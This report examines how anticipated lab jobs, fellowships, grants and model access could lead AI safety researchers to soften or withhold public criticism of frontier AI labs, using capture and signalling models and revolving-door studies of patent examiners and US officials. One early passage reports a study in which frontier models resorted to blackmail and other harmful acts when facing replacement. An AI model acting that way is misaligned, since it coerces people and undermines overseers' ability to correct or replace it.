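# How anticipated funding and future job prospects shape what AI safety researchers say publicly

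## How money and jobs reach AI safety researchers

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model deceives its users, and some concerns law and policy. The field is small. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a training programme for new researchers, estimates that 2,000 to 4,000 people work in it full-time. Some work for frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofits, universities and government institutes, where their work often includes judging the labs. An outside evaluator, for instance, is an organisation separate from the lab whose models or safety claims it tests.

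A researcher who criticises a lab this year may want a job there next year, or a grant from someone the lab made rich. Scholars of regulation call an overseer "captured" when it serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public. "Anticipatory capture" is a convenient label for capture through money, a job or access that a person hopes for but has neither received nor been promised. It is not an established term, and most of the relevant research uses other names. Economists and political scientists write about the revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and the bodies that oversee it, and about the cooling-off period, during which a person who has left a post may not work for certain firms or lobby on their behalf. Some of them defend a competence-signalling hypothesis, which holds that people who want industry jobs are tougher on industry because toughness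 displays skill. Medical researchers write about conflicts of interest, situations in which a private interest could sway a professional judgement, whether or not it does. They also write about the funding effect, the tendency of company-funded research to reach conclusions that suit the company.

In this report, an AI safety researcher is anyone whose main work is AI safety, whoever employs them, including trainees and people who live on grants. Public criticism of a lab is a statement, open to anyone and traceable to its author, that finds fault with what a particular lab does, builds, claims or lobbies for. Blog posts and testimony to a legislature count, but a private email raising concerns with a friend on the lab's safety team does not.

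Technical findings about model flaws are hard to classify as criticism of the labs. Anthropic lists, among the work of its trainee fellows, a study that tested 16 frontier models in simulated companies. Models from several labs resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. These findings reflect badly on the labs' products, and they came from a lab's own programme, but reporting such flaws is different from saying that a lab was wrong to release the products. If papers about model flaws counted as criticism, safety researchers would appear to criticise the labs all the time.

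### Routes of reward

The largest reward is a job. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives ballpark annual pay of $50,000 for a postdoc, $1 million for an ordinary frontier-lab researcher and over $30 million for a few stars. Those figures cover AI researchers in general, but Kidd said that the labs pay safety staff the same rates as everyone else in a January 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He put a junior engineer's pay at around $350,000 and guessed, without private data, that mid-level safety staff make over $1 million.

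Nonprofit pay is lower and varies widely. Kidd collected the tax filings of AI safety and effective altruism organisations in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* and found that the most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000, though such filings mostly leave out people who earn under $100,000. In the interview he put research scientists at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, at $100,000 to $170,000. METR, an outside evaluator founded by the former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes, advertises salaries of up to $503,000 and still cannot fill its posts, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), citing Business Insider. Barnes said the bottleneck was people, not money. So a junior researcher at METR may give up little or no salary by staying out of a lab, while one at a poorer nonprofit gives up half or more, and neither gets the equity that produces the large fortunes.

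Fellowships offer temporary funding and, more valuably, a route to a full-time job. The Anthropic Fellows Program runs for four months and pays $3,850 a week, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 per fellow in total. Over 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts then joined the company full time. In its job posting, Anthropic asks for people interested in a full-time role afterwards. Fellows choose from project ideas pitched by mentors at the company, so Anthropic also has considerable influence over what they study.

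Labs and their owners also make research grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a pool of over £27 million at the UK's AI Security Institute. A pool like this puts intermediaries between the companies and the grantees, which ought to weaken any sense of obligation to a particular lab.

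Some support for AI safety research comes as computing and model access. The chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use) for its evaluations, research and engineering. Money from other sources can't replace access to an unreleased model, because only the lab that developed it can let an evaluator examine it.

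The last source of money is donations that staff and investors make from their own fortunes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that all seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The company's stock-market listing late in 2026 made such wealth easier to give. These donors do not have to consult their employer, and a grantee may never learn what the employer thinks.

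### One large funder

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one source outside the labs, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gives mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. At the start of 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of this money in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (2025).

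Later figures also show Coefficient Giving providing most of the funding. Manifund's table of funders attributes to it $409 million of roughly $566 million for 2025, or 72 per cent, and $1 billion of roughly $1.85 billion expected for 2026, or 54 per cent. These percentages are rough because some grants appear in two rows. Coefficient also distributes money from outside donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, they supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it distributed across all its causes in 2025. If outside donors supplied the same fifth of its AI grants, Good Ventures provided a little under 60 per cent of Manifund's 2025 total. Its share was probably higher, because much of the outside money has gone to global health.

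Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries, which should narrow the pay gap with the AI labs. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new research organisation called Resolution, which says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient is its only funder to start. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source.

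This dependence gives researchers no direct reason to go easy on a lab, since Good Ventures is not a lab, but there are indirect links. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, depends on AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, as Transformer noted while disclosing that Coefficient is its own main funder. Researchers could infer from these ties that attacking Anthropic would hurt their chances of a grant from Coefficient, but the ties alone do not show that it would.

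Some funding goes to critics of AI labs. Tallinn's stated priorities at the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, and the fund's total nearly doubled to $64 million in 2026. A researcher who hopes for that money has a reason to criticise the labs more harshly, but also to moderate their tone. The organisation that runs the fund's grant rounds does not want to recommend work that would "foreseeably inflame and coarsen public AI discourse", as quoted by Manifund.

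### Career paths

By January 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows. About 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security by its own count, including some independent researchers living on grants. Around 10 per cent have co-founded a company or organisation. The mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits and government, so a trainee's supervisor is often a possible future colleague at a lab.

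How many alumni end up at frontier labs is harder to establish. An opt-in survey of 123 alumni that MATS ran in 2025 puts between 50 and 100 per cent of each cohort at frontier labs, but it also lists nearly all the same people under safety organisations, so the category is probably faulty. MATS's earlier review of the extension phase of one 2024 cohort is more useful. Most of those scholars had aimed for a frontier lab, but MATS found "no clear successes" by December of that year. A third were doing independent research and 17 per cent had no job yet. Lab safety teams have grown since then, but these scholars are relevant here because they wanted lab jobs they did not yet have.

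Career advice has encouraged newcomers' ambition to work at leading AI labs. In a 2023 career review, 80,000 Hours, whose advice many people in the field follow, called such work "among the best and most robust ways to gain AI-specific career capital", meaning skills, connections and credentials for later safety work. For people early in their careers, it ranked this benefit above the direct effect of the job. It also warned that lab employees might come to care less about safety simply because their colleagues care less, and that people unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure should probably stay away. These warnings concern people already working at a lab, but another line of the advice also matters for those still preparing to apply. 80,000 Hours wrote that "criticism is usually far more powerful coming from a high performer", which is sensible advice for an employee but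 also gives an applicant a respectable reason to put off criticism until after the hiring decision.

Hiring practices add to the pressure. In late 2025, MATS conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that employers give the most weight to having worked with a candidate directly or to an endorsement from a trusted colleague. Senior people have little time to supervise, so employers avoid risky hires and use fellowships as extended trials. Newcomers could reasonably infer that a few well-connected people, several of them at labs, will decide whether they get their next job. Newcomers who believe that these people punish criticism may keep quiet, even if that belief is wrong.

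### Four situations that look alike

If a researcher publishes a gentle assessment of a lab's safety report, there are at least four possible explanations.

- **A reward expected.** She thinks the report is poor, but she plans to apply for the lab's fellowship next year. Nobody at the lab has spoken to her or knows her name.
- **A reward received.** The lab paid for her computing last year, and out of gratitude or habit she reads its reports charitably.
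- **A loss threatened.** She has early access to the lab's models and believes a harsh review would end it. Here the lab holds something that it can take away, whether or not anyone there has mentioned doing so.
- **A selection effect.** She thinks the report is decent and says so. A blunter colleague thought otherwise, said that too, and either did not get hired or never applied. The lab's safety team ends up full of mild people although nobody changed a word.

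Anticipatory capture occurs when researchers soften their public statements because they hope for a job. Comparing lab staff with outsiders can't distinguish this from a selection effect, in which people with milder views are more likely to join labs, because both would make the staff look milder. Better evidence would come from following the same people over time and checking whether their statements change as a job comes into reach. Critics' own choices can also produce a selection effect. Kevin Frazier (2026) warned in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that the labs are drawing professors and students out of universities, along with the expertise needed to govern what the labs build. If critics refuse to go, the researchers outside the labs may become more critical as a group.

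Researchers are often in several of these situations at once. An Anthropic fellow, for example, already has a stipend, hopes for a permanent post and could lose a mentor's good opinion. Even an announced grant recommendation can be withdrawn. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew one after learning of public statements by the recipient that the fund found objectionable. The episode suggests that funders do read what applicants write, though Manifund's account does not connect those statements with criticism of a lab.

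### What softening looks like

Self-censorship is withholding or toning down a view to avoid the bad consequences of stating it. Silence is the simplest form and the hardest to study, because outsiders can't tell whether someone decided against writing a post or never thought of it. Milder wording is easier to detect. If "The report does not support its main claim" becomes "the report would benefit from further evidence", a reader could measure the change by comparing the two drafts, though readers seldom have both.

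Funding and job prospects can also have a subtler effect by changing which topics researchers choose. Someone who might have examined a lab's lobbying works instead on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and everything they publish is candid. This shift may have nothing to do with fear. Lab-funded fellowships and large grants pay for some topics and not others, and the researcher may have chosen a funded problem that interested them.

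Some criticism is aimed at "the industry" and names no company. A sentence like "AI developers are not prepared for the systems they are building" will not offend any particular recruiter. Sometimes the general claim is accurate because every lab has the same fault, and singling one out would mislead readers. It is suspicious when an author has evidence about only one lab but writes about all of them.

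## Why a reward not yet given could change what people say

A researcher who finds a fault in a lab's safety report, and who would like to work at that lab one day, has two things to weigh. Publishing may lower her chance of the job. It is also worth something to her, because she might influence policy or make her name, or because she dislikes keeping quiet. She stays silent when

(fall in her chance of the job) × (value of the job − value of her next best option) > worth of speaking.

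Suppose a researcher could earn $350,000 a year at a lab or $150,000 at a nonprofit. Over three years, the lab job would pay her $600,000 more. If criticism would cut her chance of getting it from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, her expected loss from speaking is 0.03 × $600,000, or $18,000. Even if she stays silent, she has a 90 per cent chance of not getting the job, but she still has a reason to hold back unless speaking is worth more than $18,000 to her.

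A prospective job can influence what a researcher says only to the extent that it is better than her next best option. Brezis and Weiss (1997), writing about regulators, described a later job as an implicit bribe when it pays more than the regulator could otherwise earn. A researcher whom an outside evaluator would pay nearly as much as a lab has little money at stake, however much she would enjoy the lab job. Her overall chance of getting the job also matters less than how much criticism would change that chance. Criticism wouldn't change the chances of someone certain to be rejected or of a star whom every lab wants regardless. The pressure should be greatest on people whose applications could go either way.

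The same calculation shows why someone might soften a criticism instead of dropping it. If naming the lab has an expected cost of $18,000 and is worth $15,000 to a researcher, she won't name it. But she will publish a version about "AI developers" if it is worth $8,000 to her and lowers her chance of the reward by only half a percentage point, at an expected cost of $3,000.

Few people do this arithmetic, but the inequality only requires them to respond roughly to the stakes as they see them, rightly or wrongly.

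Lab jobs also come with equity, so their value depends partly on how well the lab does. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) models a regulator's hoped-for job as something like a stock option, whose value climbs steeply if the firm does well, while the regulator's losses are limited if it does badly. A regulator with discretion then has an incentive to favour signals that raise the firm's value. This incentive hardly applies to most safety researchers, who can't move a lab's valuation with a blog post. An outside evaluator whose verdict reaches investors is closer to the regulator's position. Other researchers still have more to lose by annoying a lab's recruiters as the lab's expected value rises.

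### Why hope costs a lab so little

Suppose that 100 researchers want ten jobs at the lab, and each has a 10 per cent chance and $18,000 at stake. All 100 may hold back, although about 90 of them will never receive anything. Buying that restraint with cash would cost the lab $1.8 million, and somebody would probably reveal the payments. The job openings can produce the same restraint at no extra cost, because the lab needed to hire ten people anyway.

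Candidates gain nothing as a group by keeping quiet. A lab might have ten posts for 100 equally able candidates, and give a critic seven-tenths of the chance of someone who kept quiet. If everyone keeps quiet, or everyone speaks, each candidate has a 10 per cent chance. But one who keeps quiet while the other 99 speak has a chance of about 14 per cent. Keeping quiet improves each candidate's chance whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group no better off, or worse off.

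Overconfidence makes the effect larger. The lab has only ten jobs for the 100 people, but if each believes her chance is 20 per cent and that criticism would cut it to 14, she thinks she has $36,000 at stake.

All of this applies only if people who hope for a job or funding believe that criticism hurts their chances. Their reason for believing this is not obvious if nobody at the lab has told them so.

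### How hiring can make a promise that nobody states

In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) ask why a firm might influence its overseers with jobs instead of bribes. Their explanation depends on what later overseers can see.

In the model, a firm wants to make a new product in every period. The product earns the firm a private benefit *G*, but with probability *q* it is unsafe and does damage *D*, which is larger than *G*. A policymaker decides whether to allow it and relies on an expert to look for evidence of danger. The expert cannot invent evidence, but he can sometimes hide what he finds, at a personal cost *c*. Afterwards the firm may offer him a job. A new expert serves in each period, while the firm and the policymaker stay indefinitely.

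An expert who deals with the firm only once reports honestly. He knows that by the time the firm hires him, his report will already be in, so the firm will have no reason to pay him more than other employers would.

Repetition changes the result. Suppose that experts hide evidence as long as the firm has always given generous jobs to those with favourable reports, and that they all turn honest for good the first time it fails to. The firm now has a reputation to keep up. It will pay a generous salary to today's expert because tomorrow's is watching. How generous depends on how much the firm values the future, which economists express as a discount factor *δ* between 0 and 1. The largest premium it can credibly offer above the expert's outside pay is

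*δq*(1 − *η*)*G* / (1 − *δqη*),

where *η* is the chance that evidence, once found, is impossible to hide. Capture becomes possible when this premium is at least as large as *c*.

De Chiara and Schwarz illustrate the model with *q* = 0.5, *η* = 0.8, *c* = 0.5 and *G* = 20. In one period out of ten, the expert then has evidence he could hide. Capture becomes possible once *δ* reaches about 0.23, so even a rather impatient firm can capture the expert. At *δ* = 0.9, the firm could credibly offer a premium of up to 2.8, more than five times the expert's cost of hiding the evidence.

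A secret bribe fails in the same setting. Later experts see each report but not whether the firm paid, so the firm loses nothing by breaking its word, and no expert trusts it. Paying in advance doesn't help either, since an expert who already has the money has no reason to lie. Bribes can work if experts can freely tell one another whether the firm paid, or if something outside the model enforces the deal. A hire needs no such help because everyone can see it, and the firm can always justify it by pointing to the expert's skills. Nobody has to propose a deal, and De Chiara and Schwarz note that past behaviour and industry norms are enough for both sides to know what they stand to gain.

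Some of this fits AI safety well, because the labs recruit from successive cohorts of trainees, and each cohort can look up where the last one went. But in the model, the expert's report alone decides whether the firm may sell its product, and few safety researchers have that power. Many people could criticise a published safety report, so one researcher's silence is worth little to the lab. The model better fits an outside evaluator, who may have seen an AI system before its release and hold evidence that nobody else has.

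This kind of capture is hard to spot because the firm in the model can't tell an expert who hid evidence from one who found none, so it gives the generous salary to both. A lab that rewarded mildness in this way would hire many people who were sincerely content with its conduct, so from outside its hiring would look the same as a selection effect.

The theory suggests that if a lab hires people who have openly criticised it, people who later hope to work there should conclude that criticism is safe and speak more freely.

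### When speaking up marks the speaker

Besides a job, a critic can lose standing in a community. In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, Loury (1994) considered this broader risk and showed how a penalty for certain opinions can persist without anyone enforcing it from above.

In Loury's argument, a listener who hears an unwelcome opinion wonders what type of person would say it. Suppose that a community shuns people who offend its values, and that the members most faithful to those values are mostly also the ones who most want to stay in good standing. Loyal members will then keep their doubts to themselves, while people who care little for the community will go on speaking. So a listener who hears an offensive opinion is right, on average, to suspect that the speaker is disloyal. This suspicion justifies the shunning, which in turn keeps loyal members from voicing their doubts.

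One of Loury's cases is the 1980s campaign for American universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Some university presidents opposed apartheid but doubted that selling would help. In Loury's account, the presidents most committed to fighting racism also had the most to fear from looking indifferent to it, so they gave in early. Those who still resisted were increasingly presidents with weaker records on race. Resistance thus became an accurate sign of weak commitment, which made it even harder for a committed president to voice doubts.

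If people who hope to work at a lab avoid criticizing it harshly, most of the harsh criticism will come from people who would never apply. Recruiters may then take a harsh post as a sign that its author dislikes the company and would be unhappy there, and they would often be right. Criticism would then hurt an applicant's chances more, even though nobody at the lab had decided to punish it.

Loury's reasoning applies to praise of the labs as well as criticism, however. Among researchers who distrust the labs, praise arouses suspicion, so someone who thinks a lab handled a release well may say nothing for fear of seeming to want a job there. The prediction for a particular researcher depends on whose good opinion she wants to keep, and many want the good opinion of both the labs and those who distrust them.

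In Loury's account, people with moderate views "hoard" their opinions to avoid being taken for zealots, so a public debate can look more polarised than the people in it are. Speakers also soften criticism by using vague language, which each listener can interpret as he likes. Complaining about the pressure doesn't help, because the people who complain most about a taboo tend to be those who want to break it. A strong record gives some protection. Several opponents of selling the shares had solid liberal reputations, and Loury does not suggest that they lost them.

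### When honest advisers overcorrect

Loury gave no formal model, but Morris (2001) supplied one in *Political Correctness*. In that model, an honest adviser who fears looking biased may say the opposite of what she believes, a conclusion missing from capture theories.

The game has an adviser, here a safety researcher, and a decision maker, here a legislator who wants to know whether a lab's safeguards are adequate. The legislator initially thinks it equally likely that they are or aren't. The researcher has investigated, and her finding is right with probability *γ*, which is above a half but below one. With probability *λ* she is honest and wants him to reach the best decision. Otherwise she is biased and wants him to think well of the lab, perhaps because she hopes to work there. He can't inspect her evidence. He hears her opinion, acts, and then learns the truth. They then play a second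 round with a new question.

The second round is the simpler one, because nobody has a reputation left to protect. An honest adviser reports what she found, and a biased one praises the lab whatever she found. If the legislator hears criticism he knows that it is honest, and he puts the chance that the safeguards are adequate at 1 − *γ*. If he hears praise, he should put it at

(1 − *λ* + *λγ*) / (2 − *λ*).

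The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The probability of praise is *λγ* + (1 − *λ*) when the safeguards are adequate and *λ*(1 − *γ*) + (1 − *λ*) when they are not. Dividing the first by the sum of the two, 2 − *λ*, gives the share of praise that is deserved.

The adviser's finding is right 80 per cent of the time. If the legislator thinks she is as likely to be biased as honest, her praise raises his confidence from 50 per cent to 60. It would rise to about 75 per cent if he thought her 90 per cent likely to be honest, and to 80 per cent if he trusted her completely. Her criticism lowers it to 20 per cent in all three cases. A listener should therefore discount praise from someone who may want a job, but give her criticism full weight.

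In the first round, the adviser also cares whether the legislator will listen to her next time. In this example, the numbers are the same as before and a biased adviser always praises. If an honest adviser praises the safeguards and they turn out to be adequate, the legislator's trust in her still falls from 50 per cent to 44, because a biased adviser was more likely to have praised them. If they turn out to be inadequate, it falls to 17 per cent. If she had criticised them, he would have been certain that she was honest, even if she was wrong.

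Morris proves that whenever the first-round advice carries any information, criticism raises the adviser's reputation and praise lowers it, whatever the truth turns out to be. An honest adviser who thinks the safeguards are fine therefore has a reason to criticize them. If she cares enough about her future influence, the legislator learns nothing from her in the first round. This holds even though she wants to be believed later only because her advice will be good.

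Whether a researcher exaggerates or mutes her criticism of a lab depends on which bias she thinks her listener suspects. A recruiter at the lab may worry about hiring a campaigner who would condemn the company whatever it did. With that recruiter, even a criticism that proves correct lowers trust in her. She could therefore mute her criticism before recruiters and exaggerate it before legislators, who may instead suspect her of favoring the lab. She can't do both in a public post, because both audiences can read it.

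Morris considers a similar case, in which a listener suspects that an adviser may be biased in either direction. If the adviser can say only yes or no, she can safely tell the truth. If finer answers are possible, advisers move their answers towards the middle, which loses a different kind of information. Much of the cautious writing about the labs would fit this pattern, although many authors write cautiously because they are uncertain.

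Suspicion also has benefits, because it makes biased advisers moderate their advice and, over time, helps listeners find out who is biased. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest advice depends on how large each is. The loss also occurs only when nobody else can check the adviser's evidence. If she can prove what she found, concern for her reputation keeps her truthful. A test that anyone can rerun on a lab's model should therefore be less affected by these pressures than a judgement that the lab's managers are careless.

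### What to conclude from silence

A job-seeker's silence is also weaker evidence that a report is sound, but it is easy to discount it too much. Suppose that half of all safety reports have a serious flaw, and that researchers never criticise a sound report. An independent researcher who reads a flawed report speaks up 60 per cent of the time, and a job-seeker 30 per cent. If the independent researcher reads a report and says nothing, the chance that it is flawed falls from 50 per cent to 29 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if the job-seeker says nothing.

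The job-seeker's silence is weaker evidence that the report is sound, but it is still evidence. Readers would be wrong to treat it as a hidden complaint, or to count the silence of people who never opened the report as evidence.

Silence from many people can mislead more than silence from one. If ten job-seekers read the report and each independently kept quiet, the chance of a flaw would drop below 3 per cent. But if a shared fear of the lab decided whether all ten spoke or none did, the chance would stay at 41 per cent, the same as if only one of them had read it. Loury writes in a later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, that apparent consensus "can lose its epistemic meaning" when many people censor themselves for similar reasons. A small field whose members want jobs at the same few companies is exposed to this problem.

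### Reasons to be tougher

In the arguments so far, the hope of a job discourages people from criticizing the employer, except when an adviser fears looking biased. Another group of economists expects this hope to make overseers stricter.

*The Job Rating Game* (2019), an article on credit rating analysts who move to investment banks, explains why theory alone can't predict how the prospect of such a job affects ratings. If banks hire analysts in return for favours, analysts have a reason to be lenient, but if banks hire them for expertise, they have a reason to improve and demonstrate their skills, which should make their ratings more accurate.

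The second possibility is the competence-signalling hypothesis. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argued that a regulator who wants an industry job may regulate more aggressively to show the firm how well qualified she is. The skills she builds for that job can also improve her current work. Che added a more cynical mechanism, in which a regulator who hopes to strike a deal with the firm monitors it harder because she must first find something worth hiding. Some of these deals fail, and the government then benefits from her extra effort.

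Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2011), in *Credit Ratings Accuracy and Analyst Incentives*, modelled analysts who may stay at a rating agency or leave for a bank. They found that ratings become more accurate as banks become more profitable. The simple inequality would suggest the opposite if larger rewards made analysts more lenient. But accuracy may not rise steadily with the chance that analysts leave. The agency pays to motivate its analysts and gets no benefit from those who leave, so frequent departures presumably give it less reason to pay.

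What competence signalling predicts for a safety researcher depends on which skills the labs want. A lab can use someone who is able to make its model misbehave in tests, and publishing such a result about that lab's own model is a good way to advertise the skill. The lab has much less use for someone who is good at exposing its lobbying. So competence signalling predicts more and tougher technical findings from people who want lab jobs, but predicts little about whether they will criticise managers' decisions. The same researcher could speak openly about a model's flaws and stay silent about the decision to release it, which would be consistent with both theories.

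This also complicates the advice to accept a job-seeker's criticism without discounting it. In Morris's game, nobody gains a job by finding fault, but if finding fault impresses actual recruiters, some applicants will overstate minor flaws.

Zheng, in *The revolving door*, proposes a different reason for toughness. In both capture and competence signalling, officials compete to meet an industry's existing needs, but Zheng suggests that they may also enlarge those needs. A lawyer who plans to leave a regulator and defend companies against it gains if the regulator brings more cases and imposes higher penalties. She also gains from complicated rules and flexible standards, since companies need specialists to interpret them. Zheng calls this the market-expansion incentive and presents it as a possibility for others to test. He does not claim that it governs every official or outweighs other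 motives.

A working paper by Brezis reaches a related result with a formal model in which the revolving door leads to too much "bureaucratic capital". In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) explain the term as knowledge and connections that help firms deal with complex regulation, and note that officials who have it gain from complexity. Their data on senior American regulators fit the competence and bureaucratic-capital views better than simple capture.

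A safety researcher with this incentive would criticise labs freely but selectively. She would fault them for testing too little, and call for detailed evaluations that only people like her could carry out. She would be less keen on a simple rule that takes few specialists to apply, such as a ban on training models above a certain size. But she might also favour detailed evaluations because she knows the subject and thinks they work, so readers could not tell her motive from her recommendations alone.

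If the prospect of a job influences what a researcher says, she should become more careful as the job comes within reach and more outspoken once she gives up on it. Her statements should not change with her prospects if the only effect is selection, meaning that people who already hold certain views are more likely to end up in certain jobs.

| Model | Main assumption | What a researcher who hopes for a lab job should do | What would help to tell it apart |
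|---|---|---|---|
| Simple inequality | Criticism lowers her chance of a job that beats her next best option | Soften or stay silent, most of all when her application could go either way | She speaks more freely once she no longer wants the job |
| Capture through visible hiring (De Chiara and Schwarz) | The lab hires repeatedly, and later hopefuls see whom it hires | Soften if past hires were mild, especially if she holds private evidence | Hopefuls speak up after the lab hires open critics |
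| Community standing (Loury) | People who most want good standing avoid opinions that cost it | Avoid criticism or praise, depending on whose good opinion she wants | Her tone changes with her circle, even if her job prospects do not |
| Reputation for honesty (Morris) | Listeners suspect a particular bias and can't check her evidence | Overstate criticism to legislators who think she favours labs; understate it to recruiters who think her hostile | The distortion shrinks when she can prove her findings |
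| Competence signalling (Che; Bar-Isaac and Shapiro) | Labs hire for skill, and tough work displays it | Publish more and tougher technical findings | She gets tougher as a job comes within reach, mainly in work that labs hire for |
| Market expansion (Zheng) | She can raise demand for her own expertise | Criticise labs for neglecting her specialty and favour complex requirements | She is harsh about gaps in her own field and cool towards simple rules |
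| Pure selection effect | Views differ, and prospects do not change what anyone says | Say what she would have said anyway | Lab staff are milder than outsiders, but no individual's statements shift |

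## Officials who may later work for the firms they regulate

Economists and political scientists have tested some of these models on government officials, whose decisions and later employers are on record. They usually compare the earlier decisions of officials who went to work for firms they had dealt with against those of colleagues who stayed. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, object that the two groups can differ even if nobody was trying to get a job. Lenient decisions may attract offers that an official never sought, or a firm may hire people who already share the firm's outlook.

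Suppose an agency has 1,000 patent examiners, none of whom thinks about future jobs. Half are generous by temperament and grant 70 per cent of applications, and the other half grant 60 per cent. Firms hire 50 of the generous ones. A researcher would later find that the recruits had granted 70 per cent of applications and everyone else about 65 per cent, even though the prospect of a job had not influenced any examiner's decisions.

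The same comparison can also miss a real effect. Suppose instead that all 1,000 examiners would naturally grant 60 per cent, but 800 of them grant 70 per cent because they hope for a job. Firms hire 50 of the 800. The other 750 also granted 70 per cent, so the average among everyone who stayed is about 68 per cent. The researcher finds a gap of about two points, although hoping for a job raised the 800 examiners' grant rate by ten.

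Both errors come from using later hires to measure whether officials had hoped to be hired. Evidence about officials who wanted a job at a firm and never got one is more useful, as is evidence about how officials treated firms that might have hired them but didn't.

### Patent examiners

A US patent examiner decides whether to grant a patent and how broad it should be. Most applications come through law firms, which also recruit examiners. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000. The office's letters name both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

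In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million patent applications from late 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who handled them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted patents 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often to their future employers than to other firms, against an average grant rate of 63 per cent. The lower figure adjusts for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's overall success, so lenient examiners alone can't explain it. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each narrow technical field, so examiners could not have produced the gap by picking easy applications from firms they liked.

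An examiner might still have approved more of a firm's applications and later gone to work there because they admired its work. To address this, Tabakovic and Wollmann excluded all applications from the firm that hired the examiner and looked at those from nearby firms. They reasoned that someone who took a job in Chicago had probably considered other Chicago firms too. Examiners who later left granted patents 5.0 percentage points more often to other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, and 2.3 points more often to firms elsewhere in the same city. The leniency towards firms in the same postcode was more than half as large as the leniency towards the eventual employer.

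The study's weakness is that Tabakovic and Wollmann had no record of job applications, so they had to guess the possible employers from geography. Neighbouring law firms may also share specialities that an examiner favours for reasons unrelated to job prospects.

Two further tests make such explanations less likely. In years when American private employment grew strongly, the gap in favour of future employers averaged 16 points, compared with 7.4 points in weak years. Admiration for a firm's work shouldn't rise and fall with the economy. This pattern rests on only about fifteen yearly estimates, however. The second test used where examiners went to college, which they had chosen before they ruled on any patents. Examiners tended to take jobs near their old colleges, and those who left the office had granted more patents to firms near theirs. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern, so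 loyalty to a home region doesn't explain the leniency.

But the examiners who stayed probably include some who wanted a law-firm job and never got one, and as a group they did not favour firms near their colleges. Perhaps few of them were seriously looking. The study is therefore good evidence that examiners favoured firms that might have hired them, but only among examiners who eventually left.

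The leniency also lowered the quality of the patents. Those that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. They were also broader. Examination normally adds about 65 words of limiting language to a patent's shortest independent claim, but examiners added 12 to 14 fewer when the applicant was a future employer. The patents that the same examiners granted to everyone else received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those granted by their colleagues. This pattern fits both competence signalling and capture, since an examiner can be good at the job and still go easy on a few firms.

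As in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, none of this requires a deal. Wollmann thought examiners were more likely to pick up a norm of keeping their future careers in mind than to be promised jobs by firms, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches.

### Pay just below a legal threshold

Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined officials' pay while they were still in government for signs that they hoped to work in industry later. For a year after leaving, senior US federal employees may not lobby their former agency or represent foreign entities. Both bans apply to anyone whose basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Officials below the threshold avoid both bans, though other restrictions still apply. An official just below it therefore has a reason to turn down a raise that would take her over, even if no firm has made her an offer.

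The researchers obtained nearly 22 million yearly pay records for 2004 to 2021. For each of 166 agencies, they counted employees in $1,000 salary bands, fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold, and compared the curve with the actual counts near the threshold. They adjusted for the usual clustering of staff at the top of each pay grade. In 33 agencies, unusually many people earned just under the threshold and unusually few just over it. These included the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, but not the Environmental Protection Agency. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed clustering.

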